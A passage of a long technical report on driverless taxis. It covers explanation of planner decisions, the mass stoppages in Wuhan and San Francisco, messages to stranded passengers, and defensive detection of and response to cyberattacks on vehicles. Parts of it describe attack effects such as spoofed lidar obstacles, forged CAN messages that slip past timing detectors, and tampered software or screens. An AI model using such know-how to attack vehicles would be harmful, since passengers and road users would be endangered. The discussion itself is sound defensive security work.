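These delays make most such monitors too slow to intervene in the driving, but they matter less for the passenger's screen. A taxi that will stand at a junction for ten seconds can take three or four seconds to check a message. "Braked for a cyclist" can't wait that long, because it has to appear straight after the jolt.

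### Interpretable planners or explanations added afterwards

Some researchers conclude that cars should use planners people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 for using readable models in all high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that an explanation added to an opaque model can't match it completely, because one that did would be equivalent to the model and could be used in its place. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about self-driving cars, that such safety-critical systems can't rely entirely on black boxes, which nobody can currently certify as safe.

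The other camp's argument starts with driving performance. As Atakishiyev and colleagues point out, an early error in a chain of separate modules grows as it passes down the line, whereas training can tune every part of an end-to-end model towards the final result. If end-to-end models therefore drive more safely, insisting on a readable planner would improve explanations but cause more crashes. Supporters can add that text is useful even if it doesn't cause the action. Among the reliable cases in Yu's sample, the text contradicted 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 19 of the 91 safe ones. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, although most mismatches involved safe paths and two unsafe paths matched their text perfectly.

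The main question is whether readable planners drive worse, and by how much. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that the automotive community generally sees a trade-off between safety and explainability. Kuznietsov and colleagues say that this trade-off arguably doesn't exist. Neither paper compares the two kinds of system on the same roads. Even a readable planner gets its list of objects from a neural network.

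Kuznietsov and colleagues try to combine the approaches in SafeX, a framework meant to explain decisions to users and keep the AI models safe. It draws on five uses of explainable AI that they found in the literature: models designed to be readable, simpler models that imitate an opaque one, monitoring of the opaque model during driving, explanations produced alongside its output, and validation before release. SafeX is a concept rather than a tested product. Its main merit is that it treats explanation and monitoring as one job, since a mismatch between the vehicle's path and the stated reason matters as much to the vehicle's safety as to its passenger.

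On present evidence, readable planners are the better source of messages to passengers, whether or not they drive better. A readable planner can take "Giving way to a cyclist" straight from its cost table, and no published test justifies the same confidence in an explanation generated by a driving model. The car could still use neural networks. An end-to-end model could propose the path, and a small set of readable rules could block it when the gap to a cyclist is too short, with the reason recorded whenever the rules stop the car.

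When the end-to-end model itself decides to stop, the explanation it generates still needs checking. The vehicle should show that explanation only if another sensor confirms the object it mentions, the vehicle's path matches it, and tests during development have shown that removing such objects changes the model's decisions in that kind of scene. If any of these checks fails, the screen can still show "Stopped at junction. Please stay seated," which avoids giving a false reason.

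## Informing passengers, remote staff and emergency services when a driverless vehicle stops

When a driverless taxi stops, a message such as "Stopped at junction. Please stay seated" is enough for the first half minute. If the taxi is still there ten minutes later, the passenger can't drive it away and needs to know what has happened, whether it is safe to get out, who is coming and when, and how to reach a person. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, many robotaxis stopped in a single evening, and some passengers couldn't get this information.

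### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At about 9 p.m., people in Wuhan began telling the police that robotaxis were stopped in the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police said more than 100 cars had stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, includes one passenger's account. The taxi jerked as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a fault in the driving system, an instruction to stay inside with the seat belt on, and an expected wait of five minutes for staff. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button in the roof. Someone answered within about 20 seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and suggested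 getting out. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away.

This passenger reached a support agent quickly but was told both to stay in the car and to leave it. Leaving may have been right on that street, but there is no sign in the account that the agent first checked the traffic beside the car.

*消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, describes another passenger whose SOS calls kept cutting off and who needed more than 20 attempts to reach the hotline. Some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. A police officer said the doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to use them and called the police instead. According to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, local media reported that people spent nearly two hours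 inside the cars.

Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan the next day. On 2 April, the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of an investigation. The cars returned to three districts in early August, but as of 5 September the company had not published a cause, according to FintecDaily.

So the cause remains unconfirmed. The police called it a "system failure" and gave no details. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary from July, claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and followed a rule to stop where they were. It also claims that other drivers ran into the back of some of them, but it cites no source for either claim. The lost connection would fit the "network fault" that the support agent mentioned. However, that agent was speaking over the car's own SOS line, so at least one link out of the car still worked. (None of these accounts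 mentions an attack, though an attack could strand passengers in the same way.)

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The San Francisco record is much fuller because California's utilities commission asked Waymo for information. The table uses the answers Waymo (2026) filed on 30 January and takes the time of the company's public announcement from Mission Local (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
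| 12 noon | First traffic lights go dark; the cars cope |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number and replies slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and starts to park or recall its cars |
| Shortly after 7 p.m. | A spokeswoman announces the suspension |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

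The lights had been failing for five hours before the requests surged. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's product director told city supervisors that the cars were cautious at "fully dark traffic signals" as the outage continued into the evening. The sun set a few minutes before 5 p.m., so nightfall may have made the cars less certain, but Waymo hasn't confirmed this.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the commission's definition. Some of these stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although only 829 cars had been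 in the area. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders had to move two cars.

The commission also asked whether the stopped cars had passengers and how they got out. Waymo described its general practice, which is that riders should stay seated with their belts on but may decide to leave, and that support staff contact them when the software detects an interrupted trip. Waymo didn't say how many passengers were stuck or how many of them its support staff reached. A rider named Riva told Transport Topics (2025) that he tried to reach support for about three minutes, gave up and walked. He assumed that people crossing the street had confused the car, though it may have been waiting for remote staff.

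One of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned a Waymo chief executive to have the cars removed, according to a San Francisco Standard article reposted by Lightsource.

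Waymo's explanation, a backlog of confirmation requests, is plausible, and no official account contradicts it. But the company hasn't published how many requests the cars made, how long each took to answer or how many staff were working that evening. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives also declined to disclose how long the disabled cars obstructed traffic.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems partly right, since the company let the queue build up for almost an hour, but the queue formed because the cars tend to request confirmation.

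### Why many stops at once defeat the procedure

In February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide for Waymo's 3,000 cars, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents don't watch the cars continuously but respond when a car sends a request. One agent for every 43 cars can be plenty because cars normally get stuck at different times for unrelated reasons. In a power cut, however, hundreds of cars have the same problem within minutes of each other.

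A short calculation shows the effect. The rates in it are invented, because all seven companies questioned for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a US Senate office's report, refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Suppose that:

- other work keeps 45 of the 70 agents busy, which leaves s = 25 for the blackout;
- N = 300 cars are driving in the dark area;
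- each car drives for d = 6 minutes between requests;
- an agent takes h = 1 minute to answer one request.

The agents can answer 25 requests a minute, but the cars start out making 50. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest make only 25 requests a minute. Each car then goes through a cycle of driving, waiting for W minutes and getting an answer, and the average wait is

W = Nh/s − d − h = 12 − 6 − 1 = 5 minutes.

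At any moment, 150 cars are driving, 125 are waiting and 25 are getting an answer, so half the cars in the area are standing still. If only one car asked for help on an ordinary evening, one of the 25 free agents would answer at once. A company that tests its procedure by stopping one car at a time would therefore never see this queue.

Ten more agents would cut the wait to about 1.6 minutes, and clearing the queue would take 43 free agents instead of 25. If the cars sent half as many requests, the existing 25 could keep up. Waymo has marked areas that have lost power so that cars there send fewer requests. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests, which might have prompted it to act before 5:55 p.m.

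Real queues can be worse than this, because stopped cars can block each other. A commentator at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. Responding to a blocked car's request for help is useless until the car in front has moved, so staff have to handle the cars in the right order instead of treating each one as a separate case.

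Remote staff can also do very little for a car that can't continue. At Waymo, only the US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* adds that the team could only prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, and had never done so outside training.

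If the stopped cars need a visit from staff, passengers have to wait for a crew to reach them. Suppose 100 cars stop and ten crews share the work. Each crew reaches its first car after 5 minutes and another every 20 minutes after that. The average passenger waits 95 minutes, and those in the last ten cars wait just over three hours. Under these assumptions, an on-screen message that staff will arrive in five minutes, like the one in Wuhan, would be correct for only ten of the 100 cars.

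### Messages from the first hesitation to rescue

The sequence in the table would still apply if many cars stopped together. The timings and wording are proposals that nobody has tested on stranded passengers. The taxi should speak each message as well as display it.

| Stage | Message | Needed before sending it |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 seconds | "Stopped at junction. Please stay seated." | Only the fact of the stop |
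| Remote staff have not replied | "Waiting for a reply from support staff. Next update in two minutes." | Confirmation that this is why the taxi is waiting |
| The trip cannot continue | "This taxi can't go any further. Stay inside with your belt on. Press the call button to talk to a person." | A working call line |
| Someone has looked at the road | "Traffic on both sides. Stay inside." or "Get out on the right, onto the pavement." | A current camera view, or a report from someone on the spot |
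| No crew is free yet | "We don't have an arrival time yet. Next update at 9:40." | Only a clock |
| A crew has accepted the job | "A support worker in a white van will be here in about 20 minutes." | A named crew and its position |
| Smoke or fire in the car | "Get out now. Use the right-hand door." | A sensor reading or the passenger's report, and a check for traffic if there is time |
| The crew arrives | "The support worker is at the right-hand door." | Confirmation from the crew |

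The taxi should show a crew's arrival time only after the crew has accepted the job. Until then, it can tell passengers when to expect the next update, which it can deliver on time without anyone's help. The early messages should be stored in the taxi, because it can't download them if it loses its connection.

The hardest instruction to get right is whether to stay in the vehicle or leave. Waymo tells passengers to stay belted in by default, which is sensible at a junction with slow traffic. But in the middle lane of a ring road at night, a passenger could be hit by another vehicle whether she stays or gets out. No message can make either choice safe, so the company should ask the police to protect the lane and tell the passenger that it has done so. It could send the police one list of the whole fleet's positions, so that 100 passengers don't each have to call. The screen and the person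 on the phone must give the passenger the same instruction.

Waymo and Tesla give passengers a Pull Over button, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has an emergency call button overhead. Pull Over is useless in a car that can't move, so the screen should replace it with a button that calls a person.

### What police and fire crews need to know

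A fire crew that finds a robotaxi blocking the road needs to know whether anyone is inside, whether the car might start moving, and how to get it out of the way. With a human driver, a wave or a shout is often enough. Officials from the City and County of San Francisco complained in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that eye contact, gestures and conversation on the spot were much faster than substitutes such as customer service and a remote advisor.

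Emergency crews shouldn't have to phone the company for basic information about a stopped car. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told supervisors that crews can't always reach Waymo, and that when they do, remote staff sometimes can't move the car. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. A sign or outside display could show the car's number, the emergency line and whether the automated driving system is still on. A printed label would still work if the car lost power. Companies should teach crews beforehand how to switch the system off and move the car by hand.

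The car also needs information from emergency crews. In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) warned of "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency rejected the idea that these are rare edge cases and summoned developers to explain their solutions by the end of the month. The letter contains no figures, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Also in July, Zoox recalled more than 100 cars that failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency.

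Driverless cars should recognise a fire engine on their own, but a direct warning would help when they don't. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments want their "avoid the area" notices sent directly to Waymo's software. Waymo's representative said at the March hearing that he couldn't commit to that.

### Passengers who do not answer

Remote staff can't tell from silence alone whether a passenger is asleep, wearing headphones, deaf or unconscious. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who was riding home late when Los Angeles firefighters opened the door and asked if he was OK.

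Treating every silent passenger as a medical emergency would send emergency crews to people who are only asleep. The head of San Francisco's emergency department warned that any surge in 911 calls can delay help for people whose lives are at risk. But ignoring a passenger's silence could leave someone who is having a heart attack in a parked car without help.

When a passenger doesn't respond, a reasonable procedure would be to turn up the cabin lights, speak through the loudspeakers and flash a message on the screen, then have a staff member look through the cabin camera. If the car is parked safely and the passenger is visibly breathing normally, staff can send a field worker. If there has been a crash, the passenger looks ill, or staff can't tell, they should call an ambulance straight away and tell the dispatcher what they know, for example "one adult, no reply for four minutes, no crash,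 car parked at the kerb".

A car stopped in a lane with moving traffic is more urgent if its passenger doesn't respond, whatever the reason, because she can't move herself to safety. When a whole fleet stops, staff who help only the passengers who call will reach her last, so the system has to put cars whose passengers haven't responded near the front of the queue.

### A checklist for judging a stop procedure

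Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. An assessor could ask for the evidence below, preferably from a drill involving many cars at once, with the mobile network down.

1. How many cars can ask for help at the same time before the average wait exceeds two minutes? The company should provide its request rate, handling time and staffing, and not just the size of its workforce.
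2. What does a car do if nobody replies, and can it leave a live lane without help?
3. Does an alarm go off when requests rise suddenly, and who has the authority to suspend the service?
4. Does every arrival time on a passenger's screen come from a crew that has accepted the job?
5. Who decides whether a passenger should stay or get out, what can they see, and do the screen and the phone agree?
6. Do the messages and the door controls work without a network connection, and can a blind or deaf passenger use them?
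7. Do passengers, remote assistance and emergency services have separate lines and staff, so that a surge on one doesn't block the others?
8. Can a crew at the roadside find out who is inside, whether the car may move and how to move it, without making a call?
9. How long can a passenger stay silent before someone looks at the cabin, and before someone goes there?
10. Has the company analysed bad information as a hazard? Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a method that treats predictability and the feeling of being supported as things a vehicle can damage. A promise of staff in five minutes, when nobody comes, damages both.
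11. After a real stop, will the company publish how many passengers were stuck, for how long, and how many of them it reached?

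## Detecting an attack and telling the vehicle's own systems

An attack could strand passengers, and it could also make a taxi drive dangerously before it stops. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres a second, so the first alert has to go to the vehicle's own software. A detector sends its finding to the software that determines whether to keep driving, rely less on a sensor, cut a connection, slow down or reach a minimal risk condition.

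UN Regulation 155 already requires vehicles to have measures that detect attacks. But much of the response happens in security operations centres, where staff analyse data from a whole fleet. In *REACT*, Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024) consider this too slow for a moving car. They cite a warning from the EU's cyber security agency that responding to a highly critical attack could take days or even weeks. Their prototype chooses a response inside the vehicle, using the detector's findings about where the attack came from, which component it targets and what effect it has. At the dark junction, those findings might be "front lidar, false object, source unknown".

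An attack's effect matters more than its name, because a new attack has no name yet and many different attacks have the same effect. The table groups attacks by effect.

| Effect | Example at the dark junction | Check most likely to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor input | The lidar shows an obstacle that isn't there, or misses the cyclist | Comparison with cameras and radar |
| False messages | The brake controller receives the wrong speed | Message timing; comparison with the laws of motion |
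| Lost communication | The reply from remote staff never arrives | A timer for expected messages |
| Altered software | The perception software no longer recognises cyclists | Software integrity check |
| Tampered display | The screen tells the passenger to get out | Comparison of the screen's content with what the ADS sent |

(Hamad and colleagues also count the theft of information, which doesn't change how the car drives but can be a step towards an attack that does.)

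### Monitoring the vehicle's networks

The electronic control units in most cars exchange messages over a Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared line with no built-in security. Each message has an identifier and up to eight bytes of data, and most identifiers recur at a steady rate. For example, if a wheel-speed message arrives every 20 milliseconds, six in a row span 100 milliseconds. An attacker who adds a false message after each genuine one shortens that span to about 50 milliseconds, which would set off a detector with a lower limit of 80 milliseconds.

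Blevins, Moriano and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark*, compared four such timing methods on data from a real car on a rolling road. The two simpler methods did much better than the two that fitted a full probability curve to the gaps between messages. Three of the four waited for several odd gaps, on the reasoning that a false command has to keep overriding the genuine one before it has any physical effect. Detection still took only a fraction of a second.

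Timing checks miss false messages that replace genuine ones on schedule, so other detectors check the order or content of messages. In *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) tested five detectors of different kinds on seven public datasets. The table gives each detector's best and worst balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks it caught and the share of normal traffic it didn't flag. Random guessing scores 50%.

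| What the detector learns | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of messages | 99.81% (Volvo V40) | 50.00% (Kia Soul) |
| Message frequency and statistics | 98.26% (Hyundai Sonata) | 56.59% (Volvo V40) |
| Relations between vehicle states | 98.82% (Hyundai Sonata) | 50.00% (Kia Soul) |
| Signal patterns, with a convolutional network | 91.46% (synthetic data) | 58.83% (real car) |
| Signal patterns, with a recurrent network | 90.95% (synthetic data) | 66.04% (real car) |

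Each detector did well on the data its inventors had used. On the Volvo, the method that learns message order was almost perfect, while the statistical one was barely better than guessing. The researchers mostly kept default settings, so careful tuning might raise the low scores. But a manufacturer with many vehicle models would have to repeat that tuning for each one, and a detector's result on one model is weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

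The choice of score can hide a detector's failure. On the Kia data, the detector that learns relations between vehicle states scored 79.58% on F1, a common measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. A detector that labels every sample an attack would get the same score if about two-thirds of the samples were attacks. Koltai and colleagues also left out one widely cited method because its published results had swapped the count of detected attacks with the count of normal traffic correctly ignored, an error its authors confirmed.

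Nearly all of this research uses recorded traffic. A review, *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection* (2024), describes one exception, a study that ran detectors live in test vehicles. The study covered three commercial products but did not name the vendors or explain how the products worked.

### Comparing sensors and checking the physics

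A plausibility check tests whether a set of values could occur together in a real car. *ATHENA* (2025) derives rules for this check from driving records, such as how the accelerator and brake pedals move in relation to each other. It has less data to learn from for rare events. In one set of records, the brake pedal's angle changes in only about 10% of the time steps. *TRACER* (2026) applies the idea to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. If the gap widens and the car brakes harder, something is probably wrong. A failed check triggers a manoeuvre back towards normal spacing and speed, because blocking the bad signal doesn't undo what the car has already done in response to it.

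Cross-checks compare sensors with each other. If the taxi's lidar shows an obstacle that neither the cameras nor the radar detect, the lidar is most likely at fault. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a second lidar is a good safeguard against random faults but not against an attack designed for lidar. Combining different kinds of sensor is better, though a coordinated attack on several kinds can still succeed. Other vehicles could confirm what is ahead, but only within communication range.

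Tsai and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise when a small test car's depth camera was blinded. At the best threshold, they report false alarms on 3.98% of normal samples and no missed attacks. But on the full dataset of 88,976 samples, the same type of model missed about 11% of the abnormal samples, and its precision of 80.1% implies that it flagged about 22% of the normal ones. Even a 3.98% false alarm rate would mean about 143 false alarms an hour at one check a second.

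### Checking the software

Integrity checks have had the clearest results. The computer calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes, and compares it with a trusted value stored in a protected location. Tsai and colleagues used this method to check the test car's object-recognition model and its settings, and detected all five alterations in each test condition.

In one trial, the car detected the tampering within 0.030 seconds and restored the trusted files in another 0.002 seconds. It switched to backup perception software without an emergency stop. In a separate drive, it stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the tampering. These results are encouraging, but the car was a scale model that travelled at 0.33 metres per second in that drive.

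The 0.030 seconds may understate the usual delay in detecting an attack. The car ran its checks every one, three or five seconds, so a change just after one check could go unnoticed until the next. In five seconds, a full-size car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres. The tampering in the timed trial began at 25.00 seconds, a multiple of both one and five, so it may have come just before a scheduled check. More frequent checks take more computing power. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a full-size vehicle check only its safety-critical files, at staggered times or after events such as an update.

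An integrity check can't detect a false obstacle in the lidar data, because no file has changed. It would also pass a faulty update the manufacturer had approved, so the car also needs checks on what it senses and does.

### How many alarms are real

A detector that is almost never wrong can still produce alarms that are almost always false. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles that each drive 20 hours a day, with one check a second. That makes

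1,000 × 20 × 3,600 = 72 million checks a day.

At an assumed rate of one false alarm per million checks, the fleet would have 72 false alarms a day, or 2,160 in a 30-day month. That rate is optimistic, since the test car's 3.98% rate would give nearly 2.9 million a day.

If the fleet suffers one real attack a month and the detector catches 95% of attacks, real alarms average 0.95 a month. The share of alarms that are real is then

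0.95 / (0.95 + 2,160), or about 1 in 2,300.

The system has to produce fewer false alarms, since catching every real attack would add only 0.05 real alarms a month. An independent second check that passes 1 in 1,000 false alarms and 90% of real ones would leave 2.16 false alarms and 0.855 real ones a month, so about 28% of the remaining alarms would be real.

| | First check only | With an independent second check | With a second check that shares the first one's mistakes |
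|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that pass the second check | – | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| False alarms a month | 2,160 | 2.16 | 216 |
| Real alarms a month | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 2,300 | 28% | 1 in 250 |
| Attacks missed | 5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |

The last column shows how much it matters that the checks fail independently. If heavy rain causes errors in both the lidar and the camera meant to confirm its findings, the second check will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A network check and a physics check are more likely to fail for different reasons than two checks on the same images.

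The second check also makes the fleet miss more attacks, about one in seven instead of one in twenty. The vehicle therefore shouldn't discard an alarm that fails the second check. It can record the alarm and check again a second later.

Laboratory tests make this problem easy to overlook. In the test traffic that Blevins and colleagues used, 3.9% of messages were attacks, whereas the fleet in this example has one attack in more than two billion checks. Discussing that earlier benchmark, Koltai and colleagues note that even detectors with very high precision can generate many alerts in practice.

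The first alarm should therefore go to the vehicle's software and a log, and to nobody in the vehicle. The software can take a cheap, reversible precaution while it runs the second check. Security staff could receive every first alarm in the background. At ten minutes each, 72 alarms would take 12 hours of work a day, which is affordable for a company with 1,000 vehicles but no help to a car in motion. Alarms that pass the second check, about three a month, deserve a person's immediate attention. (When an occupant should hear about them is a separate decision.)

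Staff can also spot patterns that no single vehicle can detect. With 72 false alarms spread over 20 hours, five in the same minute would happen by chance less than once in 300 years. Such a cluster almost certainly has a common cause, though that cause might be a bad software update rather than an attack.

### Choosing a response

Hamad and colleagues list 33 possible responses, from extra logging to using redundant information, isolating a component, restarting it or entering a safe mode. Their software scores the attack's likely impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, adds a score for the vehicle's surroundings, and compares the total with the drawbacks and benefits of each response. It then checks whether the car can carry out the chosen response, which may require a spare sensor, for example, and tries the next one if it can't. On a small embedded computer, the slowest selection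 method took 30 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 centimetres.

Two of REACT's three selection methods require the cost of a response to be lower than the impact of the attack. This is sensible only if the attack is real, and Hamad and colleagues do assume a trusted detector whose false alarms need no further handling. Without that assumption, the rule should be

cost of response < probability that the alarm is real × harm the response prevents.

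Suppose a response would do 10 points of harm but prevent 100 points if the attack is real. It easily passes REACT's test. After a first alarm in the fleet above, however, its expected benefit is only 100/2,300, or about 0.04 points, far less than the harm it would do. After the second check, the expected benefit is 28 points, which justifies the response.

The table arranges some responses in this order. The evidence column is a proposal, not a tested standard.

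| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Record the finding and check again | Almost none | Any alarm |
| Slow slightly and leave a larger gap | A few seconds | An alarm that persists |
| Disregard one sensor | Less protection if another sensor fails | Disagreement with at least two other sources |
| Switch to backup software | Possibly poorer driving | A failed integrity check |
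| Cut an outside connection | Loss of remote staff and perhaps the passenger's call line | False messages confirmed on that connection |
| Pull over | A lost trip and a visit from a crew | An independent second check, and enough trusted sensors to reach the kerb |
| Stop in the lane | A possible collision from behind | The vehicle can no longer see or steer reliably |

The vehicle can also change its driving by degrees. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in simulation with a system called RAIL. It combines three warning signs, each scored from 0 to 1: a mismatch between planned and actual steering (m), closeness to a collision (c), and unusual lidar readings (l). The risk score is

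R = 1 − (1 − 0.3m)(1 − 0.4c)(1 − 0.3l).

If false lidar data made an obstacle appear in front of the car, c might be 0.8 and l might be 0.9. With no steering mismatch, R is about 0.50. When R is above 0.3, RAIL blends the planner's command with a safer one, which gets more weight as the risk rises. If the planner wants to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the safer command is to brake at 3 m/s², the car holds its speed when braking has a weight of 25% and brakes at 2 m/s² when the weight is 75%.

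When the simulator sent the car false control commands, 34% of attacked runs with graded responses ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 62% to 75% for three other methods. With false lidar obstacles, the figure was 11%, compared with 20% to 29%. Graded responses evidently helped, but 34% is still a terrible result for a taxi. A human also took over in 37% of the runs with false commands, which nobody could do in a driverless taxi.

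The formula has a weakness that these tests didn't cover. If false lidar data hide a real cyclist instead of inventing an obstacle, the car may detect no impending collision, so c is close to 0. Even the strongest possible lidar anomaly then gives a score of 0.30, which doesn't exceed the threshold unless one of the other signs adds something. Tests of such a system should include missing objects as well as false ones.

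A correct detection is useful only if the vehicle responds in time. *RACF* (2026), which corrects false distance readings on a small car, counts a trial as a success only if the car brakes and stops at a safe distance, so late braking is a failure. A specification should likewise limit the total delay from the start of the attack to the change in the vehicle's motion.

### When stopping is the wrong response

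A stopped car can't hit anyone at speed, and it needs far fewer of its parts to work than a moving one does. If the taxi is approaching the junction at walking pace with no one behind it, stopping is probably right even on weak evidence.

But the attacker may want the car to stop. A false obstacle works by making the car brake. If the software also stops the car whenever the detector raises an alarm, an attacker only has to trigger the detector. Across a fleet, this could repeat what happened in Wuhan. In the fleet above, stopping at every alarm would cause 2,160 needless stops a month to deal with one attack.

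Hamad and colleagues recognise that attackers can exploit a predictable response, so after a successful response their software randomly adjusts the weights it uses to choose the next one. This makes the vehicle harder to manipulate, but also harder to test and explain, since the same attack could lead to different behaviour on different days. A predictable rule that gives attackers little to gain seems better. If one sensor reports an obstacle but two trusted sensors show a clear road, the car could slow down while it checks and then continue, so a false obstacle would cause only a short delay.

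Location matters too, but REACT's prototype scores the surroundings only by speed, from 0 points below 30 km/h to 100 points at 75 km/h and above. A taxi stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road would therefore score 0, meaning no added risk. Hamad and colleagues use speed as a simple example and mention road conditions and nearby objects as other possible inputs. A vehicle in service would need those inputs to detect that it had stopped somewhere dangerous.

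Stopping at the kerb also requires steering, brakes and a reliable view of the next lane. If the attack has corrupted the side sensors, changing lanes could be more dangerous than slowing down in the current one. If the vehicle can still detect its surroundings and steer well enough to drive slowly, it should go to a safer place and then withdraw from service. If not, it should slow to a stop in its lane with hazard lights on and tell remote staff why it couldn't pull over.

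A command to stop the whole fleet needs stricter rules because it could cause more harm than the attack. Unless the vehicles have lost control of steering or braking, a person should approve the command, and the vehicles should end their trips at safe places instead of stopping all at once.

### Keeping the alert path trustworthy

An attacker who controls part of the vehicle may be able to silence the detector, forge an alarm or block the response. Designers have to assume that some component is sending false information and ensure that a correct finding still reaches the brakes.

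Hamad and colleagues put their response software in the central gateway, which connects the vehicle's networks and gives a view of the whole system but is a single point of failure. They also describe using one response system for each group of control units, or one in every unit. That spreads the risk, but the systems then have to exchange findings, and small control units may not be powerful enough to run them. A reasonable compromise would be a central system for most decisions and a small, separate one near the brakes that can stop the car if the central system stops responding.

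The separate system should have its own processor, power supply and connection to the brakes. It should only be able to slow or stop the car, so that an attacker who takes control of it still can't steer. It shouldn't accept new software through the same connection as the entertainment system, because an attacker can use a weakly protected component to reach a more important one.

Messages between the detector and the response software need authentication, so that a control unit can't send messages that appear to come from the detector. The detector can also send a regular signal that it is working. If the signal stops, the response software should treat this as an alarm and check again before it does anything drastic. The trusted hashes, the list of responses and their scores also need protection, because an attacker who could change them could make tampered software look normal or give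 stopping a better score than it should have.

Backup software helps only if it doesn't share the main software's weakness, so Tsai and colleagues recommend using different sensors, algorithms and models. Their test car returns to its normal software automatically once the trusted files are restored. On a public road, that seems too quick, because restoring a file doesn't fix the flaw that let someone change it. A taxi could finish a short trip on the backup and then stay out of service until staff find the cause.

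REACT checks the detector again after each response to see whether the attack has ended. If the attacker controls the detector, it will report that the attack is over. A check that doesn't rely on the detector, such as comparing the car's motion with the commands it received, should confirm recovery.

Displays need to be separate from the systems that detect and respond to an attack. During an attack, a tampered screen could show "System normal" or an instruction to get out at the junction, even though the detector and the brakes are working perfectly. The response software should never depend on the screen to carry an alert, and a spoken message should have a path to the loudspeaker that bypasses the display computer. An assessor can check this on a closed track by disabling or corrupting one component at a time, including the detector, and seeing whether the car still slows down and the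 loudspeaker still works.

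## Deciding whether and how to alert occupants during an attack

Suppose the taxi's detector finds false sensor data, a second check supports the finding, and the taxi slows down. The loudspeaker still works, so the taxi could alert its passenger. Whether to alert her depends mostly on what she could do in response. The answer may be different for a fallback user, who can drive.

### Arguments for telling and for silence

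The most practical argument for warning occupants of an attack is that they can act. A fallback user can take the wheel. A passenger can keep her belt on, ignore a false instruction on the screen, refuse to type in her card number, call remote staff, or get out once the taxi has stopped somewhere safe.

Occupants also have a claim to know about an attack, even if they can do nothing about it, because it puts their bodies and data at risk. But this claim doesn't determine when they should be told. A full account that evening might satisfy it, unless the passenger would have asked the taxi to stop had she known earlier.

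The argument against alerting occupants depends largely on predictions of how they would react. A frightened passenger might open the door into traffic, or a startled fallback user might grab the wheel from an ADS that was still driving well. Many of the alerts would also be false, since only about 28% of alarms in the example fleet were real, even after an independent second check.

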